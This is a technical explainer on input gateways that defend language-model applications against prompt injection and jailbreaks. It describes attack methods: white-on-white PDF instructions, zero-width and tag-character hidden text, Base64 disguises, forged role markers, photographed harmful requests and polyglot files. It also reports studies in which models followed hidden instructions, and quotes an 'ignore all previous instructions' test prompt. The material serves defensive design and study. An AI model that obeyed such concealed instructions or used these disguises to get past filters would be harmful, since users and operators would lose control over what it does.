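# Trust boundaries and input gateways for language models: canonical inputs and equal authority across text, images, audio and files

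## What a trust boundary is and what an input gateway does

An input gateway is the software layer that receives text, files, images and sound before a language model reads them. It parses each item, converts it to a fixed form, checks it and records where it came from. The model produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from everything in its input so far. In chat assistants, document summarisers and agents (programs in which the model can also call tools, such as a browser or a mail client), ordinary code around the model decides what goes into that input, and the gateway is part of that code.

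Programmers used the term "trust boundary" long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data the program assumes is trustworthy on the other. Validation is meant to let data cross the line safely. A program violates the boundary when it mixes both kinds of data in one structure, because programmers then lose track of which data has been validated. In MITRE's example, a web application stores a visitor's username in the session record before confirming the login. In a system built on a language model, the trust boundary is the line where data from a less trusted party enters a part of the system that can act on it.

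Read literally, MITRE's definition condemns nearly every application of this kind. The model's input is a single data structure, and everything goes into it.

### How a request is assembled

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages kept by the application. Each message has a role field that identifies its source as the model's provider (the "system" role), the developer who built the application, the user, the assistant or a tool. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally never sees, comes first. A message can contain text as well as images or audio. When the model calls a tool, the application adds the tool's response to the end of the list as a new message and runs the model again.

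At this point the record of the source is reliable because the application, not the model, writes the role in a separate field.

The software then flattens the list of messages into one sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or units of image and sound. The markers that show where each message begins and whose it is also become tokens. Each token then becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers. In a typical vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), a separate encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which the software inserts where the picture stood. The model computes on that one sequence. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) points out that the same mechanism processes the developer's tokens and an attacker's, that an attacker can write imitation role markers into a document, and that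 position in the sequence gives only a statistical hint of the source. An outsider could therefore forge any mark of source in the sequence.

An application can stop outsiders from producing genuine marker tokens by encoding their text so that a typed imitation comes out as ordinary characters. This prevents the crudest forgery, but models do not go by the markers alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect which of five role tags surrounded a passage of ordinary web text. The probes were built using identical passages under every tag, so they could pick up only the trace of the tag. When the tag and the writing style pointed to different speakers, style dominated. Text that sounded like the user registered inside the model as the user's and inherited the user's privileges. Other cues that an attacker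 controls, such as the text's position or a statement that what follows comes from the user, had a similar effect. Even if a gateway guarantees that the tag is right, the model may not go by it.

MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry in its weakness catalogue for prompts built from outside data, gives a simple example of the whole problem. An application explains the difference between two catalogue entries by inserting whatever the visitor types into two gaps in a sentence and sending the result to a model. A visitor who types an entry number followed by a demand for pirate verse gets both the explanation and the verse. Accepting only values that consist of the catalogue's prefix and some digits fixes this completely, because valid entries have such a simple format. Emails, photographs and recorded meetings have no such format. MITRE rates sanitising user input as highly effective against this weakness,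 which looks right for narrow fields and too generous for everything else.

### Source, authority and modality

The source of an input is the party it came from, such as the developer, the user, a web page or an unknown sender. Authority is the degree to which the system should obey instructions from that source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its ranking of sources by authority the chain of command. The provider's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages, the developer, the user, and default guidelines that context can override. Tool outputs, quoted text, file attachments, images and audio come last and have no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction in them as information about the content. A party higher in the ranking can give authority to a lower source, as when a user tells a coding assistant to follow the setup steps in a project's README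 file.

These ranks describe the intended design. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, so we have to measure what a given model actually obeys.

Modality is the kind of signal that carries the content (text, image, audio or video), and it is independent of the source. A user can type, photograph or speak a question, and a stranger's web page can contain text, pictures and sound. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) classifies attacks on separate axes for how they arrive, which modality they use and how they spread.

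Modality is not a reliable guide to source, so a system cannot simply treat typed text as the user's and everything else as an outsider's. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes an article on productivity into the chat and asks for a summary, without noticing a postscript that tells the assistant to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward them. A stranger wrote the postscript, but it arrives as text in the user's own message. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary, mention the odd instruction and ask whether the user meant it. The role field does not identify the source here either, because the postscript arrives under the user role, which OpenAI defines partly as a catch-all for data that an application supplies.

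### Failing to refuse and obeying the wrong party

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Prompt injection is content from an untrusted source that makes a model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's task. In direct injection, the attacker types into the application, as in the pirate example, and overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the system will later read it, without using the application. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

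The terms "jailbreaking" and "injection" overlap in the literature. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines jailbreaking by its result, a breach of safety policy, and injection by its mechanism, attacker-controlled content that the system treats as an instruction. One attack can therefore be both. It is clearer to define jailbreaking as the model failing to refuse and injection as the model following instructions from the wrong party.

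Defences against harmful requests and against injections need different information. A request for the synthesis of a nerve agent is objectionable whoever makes it, so a check can in principle work from the content alone. A request to forward last month's invoices to a certain address is routine when it comes from the mailbox's owner, but the same words are an attempted theft when they come from a line in somebody else's email. Bhattarai and Vu make the general point that authorisation is a property of the deployment and cannot be determined from the text. However good it is, a filter for harmful language will therefore miss a politely worded injection unless it also has information about the source.

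Older systems had the same problem and largely fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how the American telephone network once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could command the switch by whistling the right tone. In the 1980s a new standard moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form becomes part of a database command. The fix is to send the command and the typed values separately. David C thinks comparing language models to SQL injection is dangerous when it leads people to expect the same fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. David C prefers an older term, the confused deputy, for a privileged program that an outsider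 tricks into misusing its privileges, and adds that a language model is inherently confusable. Bhattarai and Vu argue that training alone can never guarantee that instructions and data stay separate.

If the model cannot reliably keep the parties apart, the code around it has to separate them as well as it can, and that code can also have faults. GCVE's *CWE-501* listing, in a public vulnerability database, includes an April 2026 flaw in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. Messages from outside programs went into the trusted system channel when they should have entered the conversation as untrusted events. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026), from October, concerns a platform for storing and developing code. A fault in how the software built the conversation could let a logged-in user place crafted content among an AI agent's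 instructions, with the resulting commands attributed to other people. In both cases the error occurred before the model processed the input. A perfectly obedient model would have made matters worse, because the input presented the attacker as someone with authority over it.

### Canonicalisation and its three rules

Canonicalisation means converting the many possible encodings of the same content into one fixed form before anything checks or uses it. The idea comes from ordinary software security. In a web address, for example, a letter can appear either as itself or as a percent sign followed by the letter's code number. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22037* (2026), a security advisory, describes how attackers could exploit this in a widely used type of web server. An operator could put a guard in front of every address beginning with "/admin", but an attacker could bypass it by writing one letter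 of "admin" in its coded form. The guard compared the raw characters, found no match and did not run. The router, the component that picks the page to serve, then decoded the address correctly and delivered the protected page.

The first rule is to canonicalise before checking. MITRE's *CWE-180* illustrates the reverse order with a program that accepts any file path beginning with a permitted folder and only then works out where the path leads. A path can begin with the permitted folder and then move back up out of it, so it passes the check but ends at the root of the disk. The fix only moves the check after the conversion. Deleting characters counts as conversion too. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, notes that removing one foreign character from the middle of a harmless string can leave a working script tag, which a check made before the deletion would have missed.

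The gateway must also pass on exactly the form it checked, because the check achieves little if the next component receives a different one. Three months after the flaw in the "/admin" guard, OSV's *GHSA-6hw5-45gm-fj88* (2026) reported another in the same package, with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. The router could now tidy addresses, for instance by collapsing doubled slashes, but the guard still received the original. If *c* is the conversion and *x* the raw input, the gateway should both check and deliver *c*(*x*), never *x*. The same mistake is easy to make in front of a language model, where a filter lower-cases and strips a copy of the message and approves the copy, but the application sends the original. However, a conversion harsh enough to undo every disguise may also ruin accents, capital letters or the indentation of program code, so the designer has to choose a form that is fit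 both to check and to deliver.

The last rule is that the conversion must be idempotent, which means that applying it a second time changes nothing:

*c*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*)

A single pass of percent-decoding is not idempotent. An attacker can encode a slash, then encode the percent sign in the result. The first pass yields a string that still contains no slash, so it passes a check for slashes, and a later component decodes it again and produces one. MITRE's *CWE-174* lists real products that had this vulnerability, including a filter against malicious scripts. A gateway can repeat the decoding until the string stops changing, or it can reject any input that a second pass would still alter. Idempotence matters more for language models than for web servers because applications resend the conversation at every turn and agents save notes and read them back later, so the same content tends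 to come through repeatedly. Idempotence protects only against a repeat of the same conversion, so a downstream component with a different decoder can still produce a string that nobody checked.

The canonicalising code can itself be vulnerable. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-41773*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, a 2021 change to path normalisation in the Apache web server let attackers reach files outside the folders the operator had made accessible. Attackers exploited the flaw, and the first fix was incomplete. A gateway that opens PDFs, archives, images and audio contains far more parsing code than Apache's path handling, and all of it runs on input that strangers chose.

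### Three readers of one input

In the web address example, two components read the same input differently. A language model application adds a third party, the user, who looks at a document or listens to a recording. The checker (such as a filter, virus scanner or text extractor) processes some version of that input, and the model receives a version that may match neither. A view mismatch is any difference between what the user, the checker and the model get from one input.

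In two of Bhattarai and Vu's cases, the model receives an instruction that the user or the filter does not. In the first, a researcher asks an agent to summarise some papers, one of which contains an order, in white text on a white background, to read sensitive files and send them out. This mismatch between user and model undermines the researcher's consent, because the researcher approved only what appeared on the screen. In the second case, the user is the attacker. The user uploads a picture containing a written request for the synthesis of a dangerous compound, and types only an innocent line asking for help with the assignment in the photo. The text filter receives only the typed line, and this mismatch between checker and model makes the check worthless.

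The earlier division also separates these two cases, since the hidden order makes a model obey the wrong party, while the photographed request makes it fail to refuse. Bhattarai and Vu describe the photographed request as privilege escalation through a change of modality. Here, modality escalation means that an instruction gets more obedience or less scrutiny in one modality than it would if the same source had typed the same words.

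Web addresses have a published standard for which spellings are equivalent, but there is no such standard for which words a photograph contains, or a recording of two people talking at once. Canonicalisation can set a picture's format, size and orientation, but it can't determine how a reader will interpret the picture. A gateway therefore also needs a consistency check, which tests whether two independent readings of the same input, or two modalities in one request, agree.

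### The stages of a gateway

The work falls into five stages.

1. **Admit.** The gateway notes the channel through which the item arrived, because the channel is better evidence of the source than anything the item says about itself. It turns away types and sizes that the application has no use for. MITRE recommends working from a list of what is acceptable, since a list of known bad inputs will always miss one.
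2. **Canonicalise.** It opens containers, decodes, and produces one fixed form for each part. A single PDF may yield text, pictures and metadata, and each part keeps the source of the file.
3. **Compare readings.** It runs the consistency checks, for instance by setting the text stored in a PDF against the text that a text-recognition program reads off the visible page.
4. **Label.** It attaches a source label, a record of the input's source and authority, and keeps the label outside the content so that the content cannot forge it.
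5. **Pass on or reject.** Content filters run on the canonical form. The gateway then delivers that same form with its labels, refuses the item, or holds it until a person has looked.

Every tool result also goes through all of these steps. If an agent opens twenty web pages during a task, outside content crosses the trust boundary twenty times, and the user's original message may be the least dangerous part of the agent's input. Attachments are hard to label because the user sent the file but someone else may have written it. The cautious choice is OpenAI's default, which gives the file no authority until the user grants it some.

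The most important requirement for the labels is non-escalation, which means that the same words from the same source never receive more authority in another modality than when typed. Designers may still give images and sound less authority than typed text, as OpenAI's written rules do. In the photographed assignment, the typed line gives the picture the user's authority and no more, so if the system would refuse a typed request, it must also refuse that request when the model reads it in the photo.

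## Reducing text to one canonical form

A gateway extracts text from files, images and recordings at some point, so the text path comes first and the other paths reuse it. Computers store text as bytes. A decoder turns the bytes into code points, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters, and a font turns the code points into shapes on a screen. The tokeniser, which splits a string into tokens for the model, works from the code points, not the shapes. Two strings that look identical can therefore reach the model as different tokens, and code points with no visible shape can put a whole sentence in what looks like a blank space.

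### From bytes to characters

Nearly all web text uses the encoding UTF-8, but many sequences of bytes are not valid UTF-8. A strict decoder rejects such input or puts a visible replacement character in place of the invalid bytes, while a lenient decoder skips them. Sivonen (2018), in *Feedback related to taking security considerations into account in informative statements*, told the Unicode Consortium that skipping is more dangerous. An invalid byte in the middle of a forbidden word hides the word from a filter, and a decoder that later skips the byte restores the word.

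Input can be valid UTF-8 and still yield code points that never represent useful text. *Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets*, an internet standard by Bray and Hoffman, lists three groups of them: surrogates, which have a meaning only in a different encoding; noncharacters, which were never intended for exchange; and obsolete control codes from before Unicode. It recommends rejecting these or replacing them with a placeholder, and it calls silent deletion of ill-formed text a known security risk. It also shows how these code points can get past a strict decoder in JSON, a common format for messages between programs. A sender can write any code point in JSON as a backslash followed by a number, so the bytes are valid and a stray surrogate appears only when the program unpacks the message. Libraries then behave unpredictably, and some silently produce an invalid string. The gateway therefore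 has to repeat the check on the unpacked text.

### Normalisation

Unicode often has several ways to write one character. An "é" can be a single code point, or an "e" followed by a separate code point for the accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) calls such spellings canonically equivalent, because they should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that have the same underlying identity but may look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2.

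Normalization Form C (NFC) is canonical decomposition followed by canonical composition. The algorithm splits each character into its parts as far as possible, puts the accents into a fixed order, and then rejoins letters and accents wherever the standard has a single code point for the pair. Normalization Form KC (NFKC) follows the same steps but also splits characters that are only compatibility equivalents, and it never rejoins those.

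| Input | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" plus a separate accent | é | é |
| ﬁ (a single ligature character) | ﬁ | fi |
| x² | x² | x2 |
| ſ (the long s of old printing) | ſ | s |
| Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а | Cyrillic а |
| unaccented English | unchanged | unchanged |

NFKC helps a filter find words that contain ligatures. Without it, a search for "file" misses the word when its first two letters are one character. But NFKC can also change the meaning of text. It turns x² into x2, so a pupil who asks for the derivative of x² ends up asking about what looks like a variable name. The Unicode Consortium says NFKC must not be "blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to changing everything to capitals. NFKC is safer on narrow fields such as user names.

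For general text, NFC is the better form to deliver to the model. The filter can also check an NFKC copy, as long as it checks the NFC text the model will receive.

Joining two normalised strings may produce one that is not normalised. If an application processes a document in chunks, and one chunk ends in "e" while the next begins with a separate accent, the joined text needs to be normalised again. The same thing happens when a later step deletes an invisible character between a letter and its accent. Normalisation therefore has to run again after the last step that adds or removes characters, or the conversion will not be idempotent.

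### Invisible characters

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions that a person cannot see. Invisible text inside each of 30 trivia questions asked for an answer other than the correct one. One encoding spelled every letter as eight binary digits, using two zero-width characters as 0 and 1. The other used Unicode's tag characters, which include an invisible counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character. The system prompt either gave no hint, named the code points, or explained the decoding in full. A fourth condition combined the full explanation with hidden text that told the model to ignore all previous instructions. Five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all older ones by late 2026, gave a total of 8,308 answers, with and without a tool for running Python code.

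The code tool made the largest difference. Averaged over all the hint conditions, it raised the share of answers that followed the hidden text from 0.8% to 49.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 16.9% to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.1% to 20.6% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o-mini's share barely changed. With the tool, a model could write a few lines of code to decode the characters, which is far easier than reading them directly. The most effective encoding also varied by provider. Given the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed zero-width text about 70% of the time and tag characters almost never, while Claude Opus 4 followed tag characters every time and zero-width text in 48% to 68% of cases. A defence tuned on one provider's models can therefore miss the encoding that works on another's. The aggressive wording made Sonnet more compliant, but Opus and GPT-5.2 less so.

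Those averages overstate the danger from an ordinary poisoned web page, because a stranger who controls only the page can't add decoding instructions to the system prompt. Graves accepts this and treats the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode. Without hints, at most 1.1% of answers followed the hidden text when the model had no tool, and between 0% and 11% did when it had one. An 11% rate would still be serious for an agent that opens hundreds of pages a day. An outsider could also supply the hint by writing the description of a tool that the agent loads.

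Deleting every invisible character as a defence would also damage legitimate text, because many languages need some of them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner inside it and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs the same character, and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" loses its proper shape without a zero-width joiner. Some emojis also depend on invisible characters, and Di Cristofaro's *Data interference* (2025) shows how several are built. The face with spiral eyes is a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a dizzy symbol, so deleting the joiner leaves two pictures. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales would all become plain black flags, because each is a black flag followed by a string of tag characters. The flag of Gabon consists of two special letters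 and would be unaffected.

Graves recommends stripping the tag block and suspicious zero-width sequences but keeping legitimate joiners, which is about right if the gateway also makes an exception for those three flags. The Unicode Consortium has published rules for the joiners, although it wrote them for names and addresses. They allow a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, and either joining character in certain consonant clusters of Indic scripts. A gateway could apply the same rules to running text, add a list of valid emoji sequences and treat everything else as suspect. Length is another good signal. In Graves's zero-width encoding, a twelve-character instruction takes 96 invisible characters in a row, which no written language uses. The rules still leave some room for hidden data because some permitted sequences look the same with or without the joiner, as most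 do in Tamil.

A gateway can delete suspect characters, escape them, flag them or reject the input, and the best choice depends on the field. Deletion cleans the text and suits long runs of tag characters in prose, but it destroys evidence and can join pieces of text that an invisible character had separated. Escaping replaces each character with a visible code, such as its Unicode number. This loses nothing, so it suits program code and anything a person will review, but a model with a code tool could still decode the message from the numbers. Flagging leaves the text unchanged and attaches a warning, which helps only if a later component acts on it. It's a reasonable choice for languages that the designer cannot judge. Rejection is the safest option for file paths and tool arguments, where almost nobody needs invisible characters, but it would irritate a user who pasted an email containing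 one stray character.

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so Unicode has invisible characters that switch direction within a line. These direction controls need separate treatment because they change the order in which a person sees the text, while the tokeniser follows the stored order. Graves cites Boucher and Anderson, who used such controls to hide vulnerabilities in source code. The Unicode Consortium allows simple direction marks in the display name of an email address but forbids controls that stay in effect over the text that follows. A gateway could sensibly apply the same rule to code and tool arguments, and flag the stronger controls in prose without blocking them.

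### Look-alike characters

A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" are different letters that happen to share a shape, so neither NFC nor NFKC merges them. The Unicode Consortium provides a separate mapping for this in *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, which is also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. The mapping gives each character a prototype, meaning the character or characters that stand for its shape. To compute the "skeleton" of a string, a program decomposes the string, removes the characters that normally have no visible form, replaces every remaining character with its prototype and decomposes the result again. (Text that mixes directions first needs reordering into the order in which it appears on screen.) Two strings *X* and *Y* are confusable if and only if

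skeleton(*X*) = skeleton(*Y*)

The word "paypal" has the same skeleton whether its "a"s are Latin or Cyrillic, so a program that compares skeletons catches the imitation.

The skeleton is a tool for comparison and makes a bad canonical form. It turns the digit 1 into a lowercase "l", for instance, which would corrupt amounts on invoices. The Consortium says that skeletons are not for display, likens them to hash codes and warns that they can change between Unicode versions.

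The order of the steps matters too. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* points out that the confusable mapping and NFKC convert some characters differently. One is the long s, which looks like an "f" but is a form of "s". If someone writes "password" with two long s's, NFKC restores the word, but a program that applies the confusable mapping first gets "paffword", which a filter for "password" misses.

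How many look-alike letters to replace is a matter of judgement. The Consortium's data includes so many Latin and Cyrillic pairs that a naive test flags large numbers of legitimate words. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, the full mapping reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters, while a hand-picked table of 47 pairs reversed only 61.8%. But the full mapping also led four of the nine detectors to misclassify more human writing as AI-written. A gateway can reduce the harm by replacing letters only in words that mix alphabets, which leaves ordinary Russian words unchanged. That would miss a word written wholly in look-alikes, such as "scope" in Cyrillic letters, so the gateway should compare the skeletons of important names separately.

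Designers may still come across an older guide called *Unicode Security Considerations*. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report* notice, nobody has maintained it since 2014, and some of its advice may now be misleading.

### Encodings inside the text

Text can contain other text in coded form. Base64, for example, represents arbitrary bytes using 64 common characters, and programmers often paste it into chats. A keyword filter won't match words encoded this way, but a capable model can decode them without tools.

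In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 the same Base64 sentence 100 times each, in a prompt that presented it as a riddle and asked only for decoding. The models decoded it in 299 of the 300 runs. DeepSeek went beyond the decoding task in 35 runs, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini in 8. When the prompt presented the same string as a code analysis exercise, no model went beyond the task in 300 runs. Whether a model treated the decoded sentence as an instruction thus depended on the framing, which the attacker may write in an injection.

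Schwarz concludes that a system should treat decoded content as untrusted until it has passed the same checks as fresh input, or stricter ones. A gateway does this by sending each decoded layer back to the start of the text path, beginning with strict byte decoding, with the source label of the item that contained it. Decoding needs a fixed maximum depth, because otherwise an attacker can nest a hundred layers and make the gateway decode them all. If the text can still be decoded at that depth, the gateway should reject it or hold it for human review.

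The gateway also has to avoid decoding text that was never encoded. The English word "test" is valid Base64, but it decodes to three bytes that are not valid UTF-8, so strict decoding rejects it. The gateway should normally pass the original string to the model as well, since the user may want help with that exact string. The filters then check the original and every decoded layer.

Disguised requests are not necessarily harmless when models answer them badly. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 300 harmful requests, each written in plain text and in six altered forms, for a total of 2,100 prompts. An automated judge sorted the 10,500 answers into harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure and a small indeterminate group.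 An answer counted as a safe response if the model understood the request and gave no usable help, and as a comprehension failure if the model did not work out what the request was.

| Form of the request | Harmful compliance (%) | Safe response (%) | Comprehension failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9 | 76.9 | 0.3 |
| Emojis added | 20.3 | 79.6 | 0.1 |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2 | 82.1 | 0.7 |
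| Cyrillic look-alikes | 16.9 | 76.3 | 6.3 |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4 | 60.4 | 36.5 |
| Base64 | 0.1 | 32.9 | 65.6 |
| Digits, look-alikes and emojis | 2.4 | 62.4 | 34.5 |

The models gave few harmful answers to Base64 requests, mostly because they did not understand them. A test that counted only harmful answers would therefore rate Base64 as the safest form by far. Of the 343 requests that had produced harmful help in plain text, 299 led to comprehension failures in Base64 and only 34 to safe responses. Mistral 7B, for example, answered an encoded request for a database attack with a recipe for tomato sauce. The protection from failed decoding disappears as models get better at it, and the three commercial models in Schwarz's test decoded almost everything.

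In these results, Mistral 7B gave harmful help with 91% of the plain requests and none of the Base64 ones. A gateway that only decoded Base64 and passed on the result would therefore make that model far more dangerous. Canonicalisation is only useful if a competent filter, or a model that refuses harmful requests, comes after it.

The pooled figures need care because Mistral 7B produced 85% of all the harmful answers. For both Gemma models, emojis and invisible characters sharply reduced harmful compliance because the models gave safe responses instead. Most of the altered forms also changed the wording or added emojis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the characters. The test had no harmless control prompts, so it's unclear how far the failures are specific to harmful requests. The judge may also have labelled too many responses as confused. A human annotator checked 29 such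 labels on the three hardest forms, confirmed 19, and considered six of the others safe responses.

### Imitated role markers

It is worth encoding outside text so that a typed role marker never becomes one of the special tokens of the chat template, the format that inserts the genuine markers. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) kept the characters of a forged marker fixed, varied whether they reached the model as the reserved token, and found that much of the forgery's authority came from the token. The model learns to give that token weight because it appears at every genuine boundary between messages during training. However, the usual safeguard misses some markers because it covers only the tokens that a tokeniser's configuration declares as special. The 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 67 distinct tokeniser configurations, and in 33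 of them the safeguard left the markers for tool output intact. A gateway should therefore build its list of markers from the whole vocabulary and the chat template.

Even a marker made of ordinary text tokens can do harm. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a fake user marker in a tool's response will often fool the model, especially when the text after it sounds like a real user's request. The gateway can also escape the characters so that the string no longer resembles a marker, but the text after it will still imitate a user's style.

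Many applications assemble their prompts with a web templating tool such as Handlebars, which escapes HTML's special characters by default. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) tests the assumption that this also protects the prompt. The escaping alters role markers built from angle brackets, but not the square brackets or hash signs that some model families use instead. Handlebars also has a triple-brace form that turns escaping off.

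Escaping must come after normalisation. NFKC turns the wide angle bracket used in East Asian typesetting into an ordinary one, so if escaping came first, a marker written in wide characters could pass through unescaped and then become an ordinary marker. A second escaping pass would also escape the codes added by the first, so the gateway should store the canonical text unescaped and escape it once, when it assembles the prompt.

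### Tokenisers and the record of changes

A string can be split into tokens in more than one way. Llama 3's tokeniser splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", although "token", "iza" and "tion" spell the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) used unusual splits to get harmful answers from models, evade safety classifiers and carry out injections. An attacker who can send only text can't control the split, so a gateway should accept text from outside as strings, never as lists of tokens.

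Differences between tokenisers create a similar gap without any such access. Schwarz put zero-width characters into a database command that deletes a table, and the tokeniser produced a different sequence, which a filter looking for the original would miss. Schwarz then asked the three commercial models to package the disguised command as data. GPT-4o dropped the invisible characters and wrote out the plain command in all 100 runs, DeepSeek did so in 92 and Gemini in 40. None of them refused. Removing invisible characters therefore lets a filter detect a harmful command but does nothing else to stop it. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) found a similar limit when it tested a sanitiser that combined NFKC, removal of format characters and replacement of look-alikes. Neither this sanitiser nor the other pre-processing defences lowered the success of two kinds of attack that the paper calls floods.

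Schwarz proposes several controls for this part of the system:

- Compare the raw text with the canonical text, and raise an alert if control or format characters have disappeared.
- Log every code point that the conversion dropped or changed, and require approval when risky ones stood near program code or a database query.
- Test regularly that the checker's tokeniser and the model's tokeniser handle Unicode in the same way.
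- Show invisible characters in generated code as visible codes, and ask a person to confirm before releasing it.

All of these measures require few resources, and comparing raw and canonical text is probably the most useful because it catches tricks that nobody has listed. Schwarz does not measure how well they work. The attack results come from text-only sessions between 20 August and 10 September 2025, with default settings and no tools. Schwarz either simulates images and sound by typing the text that a recognition program would have produced or discusses them without testing them.

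The log also needs protection. It holds the attacker's text in its original form, so an agent that reads it while investigating an incident will receive the instruction that the gateway removed. Log entries should go through the gateway like any other outside content.

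## Files and documents whose visible page and extracted text differ

Long texts usually reach a language model inside a file, so the gateway has to identify the file's format and extract the characters with the right parser before it can canonicalise them. Attackers can interfere with both steps. One file can be valid in two formats, and an ordinary PDF can show a person one sentence while the parser extracts another.

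### Admitting a file

The sender chooses a file's name, its extension and the Content-Type header that declares its format. The *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, therefore treats the declared type only as a quick check against honest mistakes. It recommends allowing only a few formats, such as PDF and Word for a CV. The gateway also has to check the file's content. Files in many formats begin with a characteristic sequence of bytes, called a signature, but an attacker can put the right signature in front of almost anything, so OWASP advises against relying on it alone. A better test is to parse the whole file strictly as the expected format and reject it if parsing fails.

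OWASP also recommends replacing the sender's file name with a generated one, mainly to protect the server's file system. The advice also applies to language models, because the sender writes the file name and many applications put it in the prompt.

A ZIP bomb is a small archive that expands to fill the disk. An XML bomb is a short document that does the same when parsed, because its definitions refer to one another and multiply. OWASP therefore applies its size limit to the decompressed contents, and the Department for Education's *Handling files*, a British government security standard, also limits the number of files in an archive. Modern Word documents need the same limits because they are ZIP archives full of XML.

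OWASP's list of threats begins with files that exploit a flaw in the parser. Each parser should therefore run in a sandbox, an isolated process with no access to the network, passwords or other people's files.

Many files contain other files, such as attachments in a PDF or an email inside another email. The gateway should send each embedded file back to the start of admission, under the same rules as a nested encoding. It should normally not fetch remote references. If a parser fetches a picture or a style sheet from an address in the document, the sender learns that someone opened the file, and the content at that address can change after the check. A fetch from inside a company's network may also reach machines that outsiders can't. When the application needs the remote content, the gateway can fetch it once from an isolated machine, keep that copy and treat it as a new outside input.

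### Files valid in two formats

A polyglot is a file that is valid in two or more formats. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a payment fraud that an earlier researcher demonstrated. The victim opens and digitally signs a PDF that authorises a bank transfer. The same bytes also form a valid TIFF image of the same document with a much larger sum. The attacker changes only the file's extension, which leaves the signature valid, and the bank's software opens the file as an image. A gateway has the same problem if its checker parses an upload as a PDF and the next component parses it as an image.

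Criminals and state-backed groups use polyglots. Koch and colleagues found 30 of them, and 15 attacks that relied on them, in public threat reports. They tested common tools for identifying file formats on a large set of harmless polyglots. The best tool reached an F1 score of 93.32% at telling polyglots from ordinary files. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged files that are polyglots, with recall, the share of polyglots that are flagged. Most of the errors were missed polyglots. A neural network that the researchers trained reached 99.20%, but they could not guarantee the same result for formats outside its training data. They did not test Microsoft Office files.

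A gateway can skip detection for images. Koch and colleagues load the picture and create a new file containing only the data needed to display it. This disarmed all 392 image polyglots in their test. They advise running the conversion in isolation because the image library has had vulnerabilities. PDFs are much harder to rebuild this way because they have many more legitimate parts.

### The two paths of a PDF

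A PDF is mostly a set of drawing instructions. Each page has a content stream that selects a font, moves to a position and draws a series of character codes. The font supplies a shape, called a glyph, for each code. A viewer can draw the whole page without information about which letters the shapes represent.

A program that wants the text has to work out the letters separately. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, describe the procedure:

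1. If the font includes a table called ToUnicode, the extractor looks up each character code there.
2. If not, it uses the font's encoding to find the name of each glyph and infers the character from a standard list of names.
3. If there is no encoding either, it treats the code itself as a Unicode number.

A PDF can also attach an attribute called ActualText to a passage, and some extractors return that text in place of the character codes. Both ToUnicode and ActualText let people search and copy text set in unusual fonts, and they help screen readers for blind users. But the PDF standard does not require the drawn text and the extracted text to agree.

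Liu and Ming define what extraction should achieve for a gateway. Let *V*(*D*) be the set of claims a person can see in document *D*, and let *X*ₑ(*D*) be the set of claims in the text that extractor *e* produces.

- **Soundness:** *X*ₑ(*D*) contains no material claim that is absent from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it.
- **Completeness:** *X*ₑ(*D*) leaves out nothing in *V*(*D*) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

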